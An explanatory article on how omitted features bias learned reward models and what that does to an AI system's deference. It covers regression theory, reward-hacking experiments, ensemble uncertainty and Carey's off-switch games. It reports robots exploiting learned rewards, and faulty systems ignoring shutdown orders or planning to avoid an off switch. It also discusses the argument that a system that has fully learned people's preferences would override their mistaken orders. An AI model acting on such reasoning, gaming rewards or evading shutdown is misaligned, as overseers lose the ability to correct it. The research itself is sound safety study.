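Even after adding features, few designers can be sure that their model is complete. In 2005, the political scientist Kevin Clarke criticised the habit of adding controls for safety. In *Return of the Phantom Menace* (2009), he argues that the mathematics of regression doesn't support the belief that including many relevant controls reduces omitted-variable bias. An added control can raise or lower the bias, and a researcher can't know for sure which it has done.

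The example with three features shows how this can happen. The table gives what each model would learn from 10,000 ratings.

| Features in the model | Weight on thoroughness | Weight on accuracy | Weight on effort | Standard error on thoroughness | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 1.00 | – | – | 0.030 | 9.0 |
| Thoroughness, accuracy | −0.33 | 2.67 | – | 0.022 | 3.7 |
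| Thoroughness, effort | 2.33 | – | −2.67 | 0.022 | 3.7 |
| All three | 1.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0.014 | 1.0 |

The model that includes only thoroughness gets the weight right by luck, because two errors cancel. An answer that is one point more thorough is on average half a point more accurate, which adds 1 to its rating, and half a point harder to read, which subtracts 1.

Adding accuracy removes only one of them. The model now in effect compares equally accurate answers, among which each extra point of thoroughness comes with 0.67 points of extra effort. That effort subtracts 1.33 points, so the learned weight on thoroughness is 1 − 1.33 = −0.33. This weight is 15 standard errors below zero, so the system assigns a probability of almost 1 to people disliking thoroughness.

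The usual checks would all favour the fuller model. Its error on held-out ratings is less than half that of the model with thoroughness alone. If the features are normally distributed, it also orders two random answers correctly 82% of the time, compared with 61% for the smaller model. Learning from comparisons doesn't prevent the reversal, because attenuation shrinks weights without changing their signs. With random pairs of answers, the attenuation formula gives a thoroughness weight of about 0.41 before accuracy is added to the model and −0.21 after. Clarke's argument also covers generalized linear models, which include the logit.

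Whether the designer should add accuracy depends on how the assistant will use the model. Suppose the assistant can add a point of thoroughness without changing the reading effort. The simple model predicts a gain of 1.0 whether or not the new material is correct. If it is correct, the simple model is right, while the fuller model predicts a loss of 0.33 and would lead the assistant to leave out material that people want. If the new material is the padding from the earlier example, which lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, the fuller model predicts a loss of about 2.5, so the assistant would leave it out. The fuller model is therefore safer against padding, even though its weight on thoroughness is worse.

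### Countervailing effects and bias amplification

The change from 1.0 to −0.33 has two causes. The larger is that adding the feature removed an error that had been cancelling another. Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda (2016), in *Omitted Variables, Countervailing Effects, and the Possibility of Overadjustment*, call such effects countervailing and show that the conditions for them are not rare in real data. Middleton, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Bias Amplification and Bias Unmasking*, call this unmasking, because omitting one feature had hidden the bias from omitting the other.

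The smaller cause is bias amplification. Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, give a formula for the case where the added feature and the missing one are uncorrelated:

$$\text{bias after the addition} = \frac{\text{bias from the feature still missing}}{1 - r^2}$$

Here r is the correlation between the added feature and the feature whose weight is in question. Omitting effort alone causes a bias of −1. With r = 0.5, adding accuracy divides this bias by 0.75, giving −1.33. Unmasking therefore accounts for 1.00 of the damage and amplification for 0.33.

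Adding accuracy amplifies the bias because accuracy accounts for some of the variation in thoroughness. Effort, the missing feature, accounts for 25% of that variation across all answers. Among answers of equal accuracy, only three quarters of the variation remains and effort accounts for a third of it, so thoroughness is more strongly correlated with effort.

Adding a feature that people don't care about can only amplify existing bias. In the earlier two-feature example, where only accuracy was missing, adding a formatting score raised the learned weight on thoroughness from 2.0 to 2.33. When the model was complete, adding the same kind of score only reduced precision somewhat. Middleton and colleagues illustrate this with phone calls that urge people to vote. A campaign randomly chooses whom to call, and only some of those people answer. Being chosen strongly predicts getting the call but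 affects voting only through the call, so adding it to the regression amplifies the bias from political engagement, which affects both who answers and who votes.

They also show that separate terms for groups can amplify bias, although many researchers add such terms because they seem harmless at worst. A preference model might have a term for each writer or rater. These terms absorb whatever is constant within a group, but if thoroughness differs mainly between groups, they also remove most of the useful variation in thoroughness. Omitted variables can then more easily confound the variation that remains.

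The risk of adding a feature depends on whether the two biases are in the same direction. If they are, removing one usually helps. With r = 0.5, the total bias grows only if the feature still missing causes more than three times as much bias as the one added. With r = 0.9, it grows if the missing feature causes more than about a quarter as much bias as the added one, so adding a feature closely tied to thoroughness is risky even when people care about that feature. If the biases are in opposite directions, Steiner and Kim find that the total always grows when the missing feature's bias is more than half the size of the added one's.

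A designer often can't tell which of these cases applies. Suppose that omitting accuracy and omitting an unknown feature each bias the thoroughness weight by 1, and that the unknown feature's bias is equally likely to be upward or downward. If both are omitted, the error is either 0 or 2, with an average of 1. Adding accuracy makes the error 1.33 in either case, which is worse on average but better than the worst case of 2.

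Steiner and Kim show that adding a feature can increase the bias even when that feature is correlated with the missing one. The added feature takes over part of the missing feature's effect, but the correlation can also strengthen the bias amplification. In one of their examples, where the added feature strongly determines the feature of interest, the bias can grow even if the added and missing features are almost perfectly correlated.

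Measurement error complicates the choice further. If half the variance of an automatic accuracy score were random error, adding the score would move the thoroughness weight only to 0.43, which is closer to the truth than the −0.33 a perfect score produces. This is no reason to prefer noisy scores, because the noisy score does less damage here only by correcting less for accuracy, and it would also help less where that correction is useful.

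Clarke and colleagues also found that neither balance tests nor sensitivity analysis protects against this mistake when used to justify an extra variable. In the running example, adding effort instead of accuracy raises the robustness value against a weight of zero from 28% to 64%, but moves the thoroughness weight from the correct 1.0 to 2.33.

### The argument over standard errors

Part of the dispute is about precision. In *The Phantom Menace of Omitted Variables*, Vance and Ritter (2012) objected to Clarke's claim that adding a control never reduces the variance of the other estimates. They showed that it can, and suggested that this alone may justify including a relevant control, particularly one only weakly correlated with the variable of interest. Clarke (2012) replied in *More Phantom Than Menace* that a fall in the standard errors is unlikely and that the trade-offs of adding a control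 are too large.

The formula for the standard error shows what they disagree about. For the thoroughness weight,

$$\text{standard error}^2 = \frac{\text{unexplained variance of the ratings}}{n \times \text{variance of thoroughness not predicted by the other features}}$$

Adding a feature lowers the top of the fraction, the unexplained variance, if people care about that feature, and lowers the bottom if the feature is correlated with thoroughness. In the running example, adding accuracy cuts the top from 9 to 3.7 and the bottom by a quarter, so the standard error falls from 0.030 to 0.022. If the correlation were 0.9, the bottom would fall by 81%, and the estimate would become more precise only if the top fell by more than that.

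Vance and Ritter are right that adding a feature can shrink the standard error, and this may be common in preference models because people care a great deal about some of the features a designer is likely to add. But a smaller standard error is a poor reason to add a feature to a model that decides when to defer. In the running example, the added feature makes the estimate more precise but also wrong, so a system that defers only when it is in doubt would be less likely to defer to someone who asked for a more thorough answer.

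### An experiment with learned rewards

Regression theory describes simple models that learn from ratings, but Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested neural network reward models. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A known true reward determined which of two movements was preferred. The reward models learned from 52,326 such preferences and received all the information needed to work out the true reward.

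Tien and colleagues then trained one robot to maximize the learned reward and another to maximize the true one, and measured how often each succeeded.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

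In all three tasks, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the robot that did the task well, so the failures were not due to poor optimization. In the reaching task, the robot trained on the learned reward had learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. It scored 45.0, while the robot that did the task well scored 3.4.

Spinning scored well because the reward model relied on a distractor, the speed of the joints. Joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the model gave it a small positive weight. That did little harm while speeds stayed in the usual range, but a spinning arm moves far faster. The same could happen with the assistant. An error of 0.02 in the weight on formatting hardly matters when answers are within a few points of the average for formatting, but it adds 2 points to the score if the assistant can raise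 formatting by 100.

Removing the distractors drastically improved performance in the reaching task, and the more of them Tien and colleagues left in, the worse the robot did. The theorem that irrelevant features are harmless in a complete model does not rule this out, because it describes the average estimate in a linear regression, while the robot searches for behaviour that the learned model overvalues because of its remaining errors. The data may also have been more limited than the number of comparisons suggests. The 52,326 comparisons probably came from a few hundred movements, since 324 movements can be paired in exactly that many ways, and all of the movements were produced by adding random actions to a skilled robot's behaviour.

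In the feeding task, removing distractors didn't help, because the misleading feature was a relevant one. Nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front. For those movements, the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth predicts reward about as well as the distance between them does, and the network learned the signed difference. The robot then carried the spoon towards the back of the person's head, where the difference is negative and the learned reward is higher. To avoid this, the training data needed movements that went past the mouth, not an extra feature.

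Hiding a relevant feature did even more damage. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe every relevant feature and 4% of the time when it could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the food's position was needed to learn the goal but not to carry it out. The reward model put too much weight on the relevant features it could observe and also gave weight to irrelevant ones, including a joint angle. This is omitted-variable bias in a neural network, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the wrong weights from the effect of leaving the food out of the score.

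In the scratching task, the robot kept failing even after Tien and colleagues added more data, enlarged the network and removed the distractors. It improved drastically once they added a feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. The network already had all the information needed to compute this feature, but had not learned to combine it.

These experiments don't test Clarke's claim directly, because none of them added one relevant feature while leaving out another with the opposite effect, and the preferences came from a formula rather than from people. They do show that accuracy on new comparisons is a poor basis for choosing between models. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the simulated preferences, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models trained on less data that had 98.5%.

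Later work has tried to teach a reward model which features matter. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, people give a reason with each preference, and the method uses that reason to steer what the model learns from the comparison. The resulting reward models relied significantly less on distractors than those from earlier methods, and they transferred without further comparisons to new tasks where the same reasons applied. Someone who reads the reasons might also find a feature that the designer never thought of.

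*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* instead splits a language model's internal representation into factors that determine the true reward and factors that don't, such as length and style, and filters out the second group. This requires correctly judging which group a feature belongs in. The people in the running example dislike effort, so if length is the model's only sign of effort, filtering it out would create the omission that produced the −0.33.

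### Choosing which features to add

Steiner and Kim conclude that without reliable knowledge of how the data arose, it seems impossible to know whether adjusting for a set of variables reduces the bias. Partial knowledge can still help, and a designer often has some. For example, people can say what they care about, and the designer may know how the answers were written.

The best features to add are ones that people care about for their own sake and that vary fairly independently of the features already in the model. Adding a feature that people care about removes a real source of error, and its independence keeps it from amplifying the remaining bias much. An added feature that has a correlation of 0.1 with thoroughness multiplies the remaining bias by 1.01, while one with a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by 5.3. A feature that mainly reflects what made an answer thorough, such as an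 instruction to the writer to cover every point, is a bad candidate because raters have no reason to care about it.

Features that bias a weight in opposite directions when left out should be added together. A team that measures accuracy because thorough answers tend to be accurate should also look for things people dislike that come with thoroughness. In this example that is effort, and the model with all three features gets every weight right. *Balanced Variable Addition in Linear Models*, by De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi, studies the general conditions under which extra variables are a "balanced addition" to a regression that remains incomplete.

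Some features should stay out because they result from the feature whose weight is being estimated. Mändli and Rönkkö give the example of a study of height and earnings that controlled for body weight, which depends on height. The equivalent in a preference model would be controlling for how useful the reader found the answer. If thoroughness matters to people because it makes answers useful, the weight on thoroughness would fall towards zero, and the assistant would conclude that people don't value it.

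A low correlation with ratings is not a good reason to drop a feature. Suppose people care only about thoroughness, with a weight of 1, and jargon, with a weight of −0.5, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. The ratings are then uncorrelated with jargon, because the thoroughness that accompanies jargon exactly offsets its harm. Mändli and Rönkkö's simulations show that dropping such variables can bias the estimates. Dropping jargon here would lower the learned weight on thoroughness to 0.75.

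Features that the assistant can change are worth including even if they make another weight worse, as accuracy did in the padding example. If the model omits such a feature, the assistant can sacrifice it without lowering its score. If adding the feature changes the sign of another weight, both the old and new values of that weight may be wrong.

### Changing the data instead of the model

Designers can only add features they have thought of and can measure, but varied data can reveal that a feature is missing even when nobody has identified it. Suppose the designer of the model with thoroughness and accuracy collects ratings from a second source, where skilled editors have made thorough answers as easy to read as short ones. The model learns a weight on thoroughness of −0.33 from the first source and 1.0 from the second. If people's tastes are the same in both sources, a complete model would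 learn the same weight from each, so the gap indicates that something is missing. Pooling the sources would hide the gap. With equal numbers of ratings and the same averages in both, the model would learn a weight of 0.33, with a small standard error.

Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, study a system that infers another system's reward from its behaviour. In any single environment, many rewards explain that behaviour equally well. They prove that combining the estimates from sufficiently diverse environments cancels the resulting bias, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. That condition fails when a feature is missing, so the result doesn't extend to omitted-variable bias.

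An experiment goes further, because it breaks the correlation that causes the bias. The designer could have an editor add one point of thoroughness to existing answers, keeping accuracy and effort the same, then ask people to rate both versions. Taking the difference between the two ratings cancels out everything else about the answer, including features that nobody has listed. With 100 such pairs, the average difference would be about 1.0 with a standard error of 0.14. That is precise enough to show that the estimate of −0.33 from 10,000 ordinary ratings was wrong, even though the number of ratings had made it look certain.

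Editors may not be able to hold effort fixed, since more material usually takes longer to read. If each added point of thoroughness also raises effort by half a point, the experiment will estimate an effect of 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. That is the right number for deciding whether to make answers longer in that way, even though the weight on thoroughness itself is 1. It applies only to the kind of edit that people rated, so the designer should test the edits the assistant will make.

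In such experiments, attenuation still shrinks the weights if people compare edited answers to unrelated ones instead of rating two versions of the same answer. The assistant also still can't recognize an inaccurate answer unless the designer adds accuracy to the model. Tien and colleagues suggest that collecting feedback in rounds, as the robot's behaviour changes, may ease some of the failures they found, but they regard learning a reward from partly unobservable causes as an open problem.

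## Whether a wider model keeps a system cautious

Adding a feature can make the estimate of a weight less accurate, but it might still be worthwhile if it kept the system responsive to objections. A system with a short list of features may be unable to represent the reason for an objection, while one that has ruled nothing out can treat the objection as evidence about what the person wants. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers who want obedience to err towards a more complex model.

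Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote that paper, makes a broader argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine that is certain of its objective, he argues, will pursue it whatever people say, while one that knows it is uncertain has reason to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off. A wide hypothesis space might preserve that uncertainty, depending on how the system learns, what it expects to learn from people, and what its designer assumed at the start.

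### Why extra features made robots more obedient

The main evidence that a wider model keeps a system cautious comes from simulations by Milli and colleagues, in which robots whose models included superfluous features obeyed more than robots with the correct model. They don't explain this finding, but their other results suggest a mechanism. After every order, the robot re-estimates the feature weights by maximum likelihood, then uses the new estimate to decide whether to obey. If some set of weights explains every order so far, including the latest, the robot obeys. Each extra feature gives it another way to find such weights.

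An extreme case shows how far this can go. Suppose a person repeatedly orders one of two actions by tossing a coin, so the orders contain no information about preferences. If the robot has d independent, normally distributed features, a theorem that the mathematician J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 gives the probability that some set of weights explains all of the first n orders:

$$P(n,d) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

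| Features | 10 orders | 20 orders | 40 orders | 60 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.04% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 0.05% | practically 0 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.4% |

A robot with 20 features would obey the first 20 coin tosses because it would have more weights to adjust than orders to fit, which is ordinary overfitting. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, the person chose among ten actions, so each order implied that one action was better than nine others. Such an order rules out more weights than a choice between two actions does, so the effect fades sooner.

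Superfluous features delay the fall in a robot's obedience but don't prevent it. The robot still eventually learns the true weights, and then follows only the optimal orders, just as a robot with the correct model does.

The robot acts as if its latest estimate were certain, so its early obedience doesn't reflect well-calibrated uncertainty. If a robot instead averages over a posterior, adding features could make it more or less obedient, depending on the prior that comes with them.

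### Objections that a wide model explains away

A model can have many features and still lack the one that matters. Suppose an assistant scores answers on 20 features of style, such as sentence length and the number of headings, but has no feature for accuracy. A user sees 20 pairs of answers and rejects the one in each pair that contains a false statement. Because there are as many features as choices, some combination of style weights will almost always explain all 20 rejections. The assistant accepts every rejection and may conclude that this user dislikes long sentences and tables. Its next answers will differ in style but be no more accurate.

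For the same reason, the tests for a missing feature described earlier get weaker as a model grows. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with an expressive model can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in people's behavior. They also doubt that enlarging the hypothesis space as data arrive would solve the problem, because the robot could overfit to the most recent data.

A narrow model is more likely than a wide one to lack the right feature, but it also stops fitting the data sooner, which gives the designer a chance to notice the problem.

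### Fully updated deference

Deference declines even if the model is complete and the system learns from it correctly. If a person gives the best possible order 70% of the time, a robot that has learned the true weights of that person's preferences will obey 70% of orders and override the rest.

AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital essay *Problem of fully updated deference* describes the general difficulty. Designers might define a system's goal as whatever people really want and leave the system uncertain about what that is. They could then tell it to allow a shutdown because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. But if their knowledge is what makes deference worthwhile, the system would do better to acquire that knowledge by observing them and then act on it. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. Yudkowsky presents this as an obstacle to any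 attempt to get deference from uncertainty.

A system can stop deferring even while it is uncertain. Suppose an assistant thinks the weight on thoroughness is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and it is considering an addition that makes an answer one point more thorough but takes reading time worth 1.5 points. The addition is worth either −0.5 or +1.5, so making it without asking is worth 0.5 on average. If the person knows the right weight and never errs, asking first is worth 0.75. If the assistant believes the person can't tell either, asking adds nothing and the assistant goes ahead, though it is as unsure as before. It has a reason to wait only if it expects the person's decision to contain information.

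If a system has learned what people want, it would serve them better by overriding a mistaken order than by deferring to it. Milli and colleagues' theorems support this position, at least as a long-term aim. But designers value deference partly as insurance in case the system hasn't learned what people want. A system with a missing feature also updates fully, but to the best-fitting wrong value, and it may be unable to distinguish this from having learned the right one.

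Another reply is that a real system never finishes updating, because people's tastes change, new situations raise new questions, and nobody can compute an exact posterior over human values. That is probably true, but the system's reason to wait can become negligible long before it finishes learning, as it did after 100 ratings in the example of the longer answer.

A designer could slow this down by telling the system that tastes drift. If the standard deviation of the thoroughness weight stayed at about 0.5, the assistant would still consult someone who errs up to 7% of the time. To keep it there, the designer would have to assume that the weight shifts by about 0.125 after every rating, which adds up to a typical shift of a full point over 64 ratings. Few people's tastes are that unstable, and the estimate would still be centred on 2.0. The assistant would ask more often, but for a reason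 unrelated to what its model is missing.

### The prior and the data

The number of hypotheses is a poor predictor of how uncertain a system will remain. Its uncertainty depends more on how the prior distributes probability among the hypotheses and on whether the data can distinguish between them.

Suppose that in the training data, accuracy rises by exactly half a point with each point of thoroughness. If t is the weight on thoroughness and w the weight on accuracy, the ratings determine the sum t + 0.5w, which is 2.0, but not the individual weights. The true weights are t = 1 and w = 2, but t = 2 and w = 0 fit the ratings equally well.

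The assistant is again considering an addition that would increase thoroughness by one point and reading time by 1.5 points, without improving accuracy. The addition's value is t − 1.5, which equals 0.5 − 0.5w. The table compares four assistants after 10,000 ratings, all with a vague prior on the thoroughness weight. The formatting features are uncorrelated with thoroughness, and people don't care about them.

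| Model and data | Estimated value of the addition | Standard deviation | Gain from waiting for a person who never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness and 50 formatting features | +0.5 | 0.01 | practically 0 |
| Thoroughness and accuracy, with a prior of 0 ± 0.1 on the accuracy weight | +0.5 | 0.05 | practically 0 |
| The same features, with a prior of 0 ± 2 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.198 |
| The same features and a prior of 0 ± 2, but with data in which the correlation is only 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

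The assistant with 51 features is almost certain but wrong. The second assistant's hypothesis space contains the truth, but its prior puts the true accuracy weight 20 standard deviations from its mean, and these data can never correct that. The third has only two features, but it has a good reason to ask and would still have one after a million ratings of the same kind. The fourth has data that separate the two features, so it has learned the right weights and leaves the addition out without asking, as the person would want.

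A designer who wants a model to stay cautious therefore has to include the right feature, allow that it may matter a lot, and accept that the caution will go away as informative data arrive. The first two steps require some idea of which features might be missing.

### Ensembles of neural reward models

Neural reward models should be the best case for a wider model, because the language model inside one can distinguish far more properties of a text than any designer would list. Developers often estimate a reward model's uncertainty by training an ensemble, a group of models with different random starting points or data samples, and measuring how much its members disagree.

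Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how well this works. They trained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times per task, again varying the seed, for a total of 25 reward models for each task and size.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. In comparisons of summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to pick the best of 16 answers, two models with different initial training disagreed more than half the time. Disagreement also grew as a language model was trained to maximise one model's reward, especially when it was only weakly constrained to stay close to its original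 behaviour. Disagreement can therefore be a sign that a system has reached cases where its training data no longer determine which answer is better.

Averaging the scores of several reward models helped somewhat. In the summary task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the starting model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their initial training and 90% for ensembles whose members didn't.

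But the language models also learned to raise their scores in ways that every member of the ensemble rewarded. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers in the human data, so people had shown no clear preference for them. After the chatbot was trained against the ensemble, roughly half of its answers contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers.

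Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can push a language model's answers into regions where all the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The models they tested were small by current standards, and the result is three years old, but the explanation doesn't depend on model size.

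In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used an ensemble's disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label next. According to Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, this worked no better than choosing comparisons at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the model's actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results by varying the pretraining, which supports that explanation.

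### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab's own contribution is a mathematical account of what disagreement can and can't detect. They consider several automated evaluators, or judges, that score the same answers. Leaving aside constant offsets, each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error c that all the judges share and an error u that is specific to that judge. If these errors are independent of one another, then with J judges,

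$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores around their average. The error the judges share doesn't affect this variance, and adding judges doesn't reduce that error.

In the running example, suppose five models each learn from their own 10,000 ratings and all leave out accuracy. Their thoroughness weights differ by about 0.02, so the expected disagreement on a typical answer is about 0.0003. The shared error, which comes from the part of accuracy that thoroughness doesn't predict, has a variance of 3. All five models also predict a gain of about 2.0 from a point of padding that lowers the answer's value by 0.6.

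Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can uncover an error that all the judges share. Adding any property of the answers to their true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. If five models all give a padded answer a high score, the scores are equally consistent with a good answer and with an omission that all five share. Telling these apart requires outside evidence about quality or some further assumption.

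In one of the tests on real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The standard formula for this equivalent number is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The result implies a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent number above 1.8.

The true figure could be higher, because Afrin and Shihab had to use another learned model as a stand-in for true quality when measuring errors, and noise in that model's scores is indistinguishable from an error the judges share. When they compared two such reference models from different families, the correlation between the rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two models tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

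They also tested whether penalizing answers on which the judges disagree helps. Five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems with known solutions. Selecting by the judges' plain average gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and selecting with the penalty gave one for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The model that wrote the answers was small and solved few problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

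### Acting on uncertainty that leaves out the bias

Better estimates of uncertainty wouldn't necessarily solve this. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of attaching confidence intervals to reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was usually below 10 percentage points. Gains diminished as models grew larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence. But its calibration charts also show that a small model was slightly overconfident when its predictions were certain.

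These intervals cover only the uncertainty from limited data. The framework assumes that a fixed reward function underlies people's choices and treats all other variation as noise, so the effect of an omitted feature would count partly as noise. Good calibration doesn't rule out an omission either, because a model that omits accuracy as a feature can still fit its training data perfectly. *RewardUQ* deliberately did not test training a language model on these rewards, which is when the omission would do the most harm.

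Other researchers have built the uncertainty into training. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. Their method discourages a language model from changing its behaviour where the reward models disagree. In a simulated choice among three options, ignoring the disagreement gave a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, and accounting for it reduced that chance to 0.15%.

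The guarantee behind this method assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus random noise with an average of zero, so it doesn't cover cases where the estimates share a bias. In the running example, the padded answer has a high score and very little disagreement, so a system that avoids disagreement would tend to choose it.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes a similar assumption explicit. Singha's method combines the disagreement among an ensemble's value estimates, σ_m, with the disagreement among human annotators, σ_h. With the settings used in the experiments, it scores an action with average estimated value μ as

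$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}$$

The method assumes that the expected gap between the learned and true rewards is no larger than some increasing function of the two uncertainties. An agent can learn something from low uncertainty only if that function is small when both uncertainties are near zero. A missing feature breaks this assumption. If the five thoroughness models disagree by 0.02 about the padding, and annotators who can't check facts all approve of it, the method lowers its score only from 2.0 to 1.96, even though the true value is −0.6.

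Singha tested the method in a simulated grid where an agent could collect 10 points at a goal or enter traps that gave 4 points but did harm by the true measure. In the largest grid, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard learning algorithm. However, the three annotators were simulated, and one of them gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere (a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.2), so annotator disagreement marked the traps by design.

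That may not explain the whole effect. In a smaller grid, discounting by the ensemble's disagreement alone reduced trap visits from about 16 to 4 per episode, and adding the annotators' disagreement brought them to about zero. Singha concedes that an ensemble can reach "spurious agreement" and relies on the annotators to catch such cases. Their disagreement can reveal a missing feature only if some of them notice it and others don't.

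### When disagreement reveals a missing feature

Disagreement within an ensemble can expose an omission that only some of its models share. Suppose accuracy and thoroughness always rise together in the training data, as in the table of four assistants. Half of the models might then learn a weight of 2 on thoroughness and none on accuracy, while the other half learn the true weights. Both halves fit the data equally well and agree on every familiar answer. For a point of padding, however, the first half predicts a gain of 2.0 and the second a loss of 0.6.

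If the system gives each half equal weight, padding the answer is worth 0.7 on average and letting a person who never errs decide is worth 1.0, so the system now has a substantial reason to ask. If every member of the ensemble had left out accuracy, the system would have almost no reason to ask.

Members are more likely to split in this way if they differ in ways that affect which properties they notice. Changing the seed of the initial training had a larger effect than changing the seed of the last stage, and using different sources of data or kinds of rater might have a larger effect still. The system also has to compare members on answers whose accuracy and thoroughness differ, because the members in this example agree on the rest. Disagreement on those answers is a good reason to consult someone, but agreement is a much weaker reason not to, unless an independent check, such as an exact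 test of correctness, supports it.

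## Safeguards that do not depend on the preference model

An ensemble can't reveal a feature that all its models leave out, so a designer may want people to be able to stop the system regardless of what it estimates they prefer.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a system has its own reason to preserve people's ability to correct it only if it has well-founded uncertainty about its objective and correctly models humans as the source of that objective. A missing feature can undermine both conditions. Deference that follows from an objective may also stop where the designer doesn't want it to. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses a robot built to preserve people's ability to achieve their goals. The robot would probably let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because the people who rely on it would permanently lose its help.

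### A robot with a sign error

Carey's games show how valuable a built-in shutdown response can be. A robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is either 0 or 1, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ, but the robot assigns each value a probability of one half. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function. The robot then values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54, and doesn't know about the error.

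Both of those values are above 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders and however much it learns about θ. In 5% of cases, the error occurs and θ = 1. The payoff in each of these cases is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person orders.

Carey then adds an off switch that the person can use after the robot has chosen the risky action but before it takes effect. Shutting down is worth 0. The table shows what happens if the person always orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot disobeys.

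| How the robot treats a shutdown order | Correct reward function (90%) | Sign error, θ = 0 (5%) | Sign error, θ = 1 (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs it against its own estimate | 1 | 2 | −50 | −1.5 |
| Always shuts down | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The robot in the first row ignores the order because its faulty reward function scores carrying on above shutting down for either value of θ. Distrust isn't the reason, since the robot assumes that people make mistakes less than 1% of the time.

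A built-in response works only in the situations it covers. A robot that plans ahead and knows about the response will count a shutdown as a loss, so a faulty robot may prefer a plan that avoids those situations. When Carey makes such a plan available, the expected value is negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably help. If the reward is too large, even a robot with the correct reward function shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the robot expects to gain by continuing, a trivial advantage can determine whether it avoids the switch.

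Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could rigorously verify, and which would work even if the rest of the system contained large errors. The system would also need to have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not build one.

### What carries over to a missing feature

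In Carey's games, the robot is uncertain about the parameter θ but certain of the reward formula that contains it, so it cannot learn from any order that the formula is wrong. A system whose preference model omits a feature is likewise unable to consider that the model might be wrong in this way. The omission can even reverse the sign of an action's estimated value, as when the assistant pads an answer because its model counts the padding as an improvement.

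Carey's example does not show how large the loss from a missing feature would be. The sign error in that example makes the worst outcome look like the best one, whereas a missing feature reverses only some decisions. The harm then depends on how far the system can lower that feature. The 10% figure is also an assumption, and a designer would have to judge how likely an omission is.

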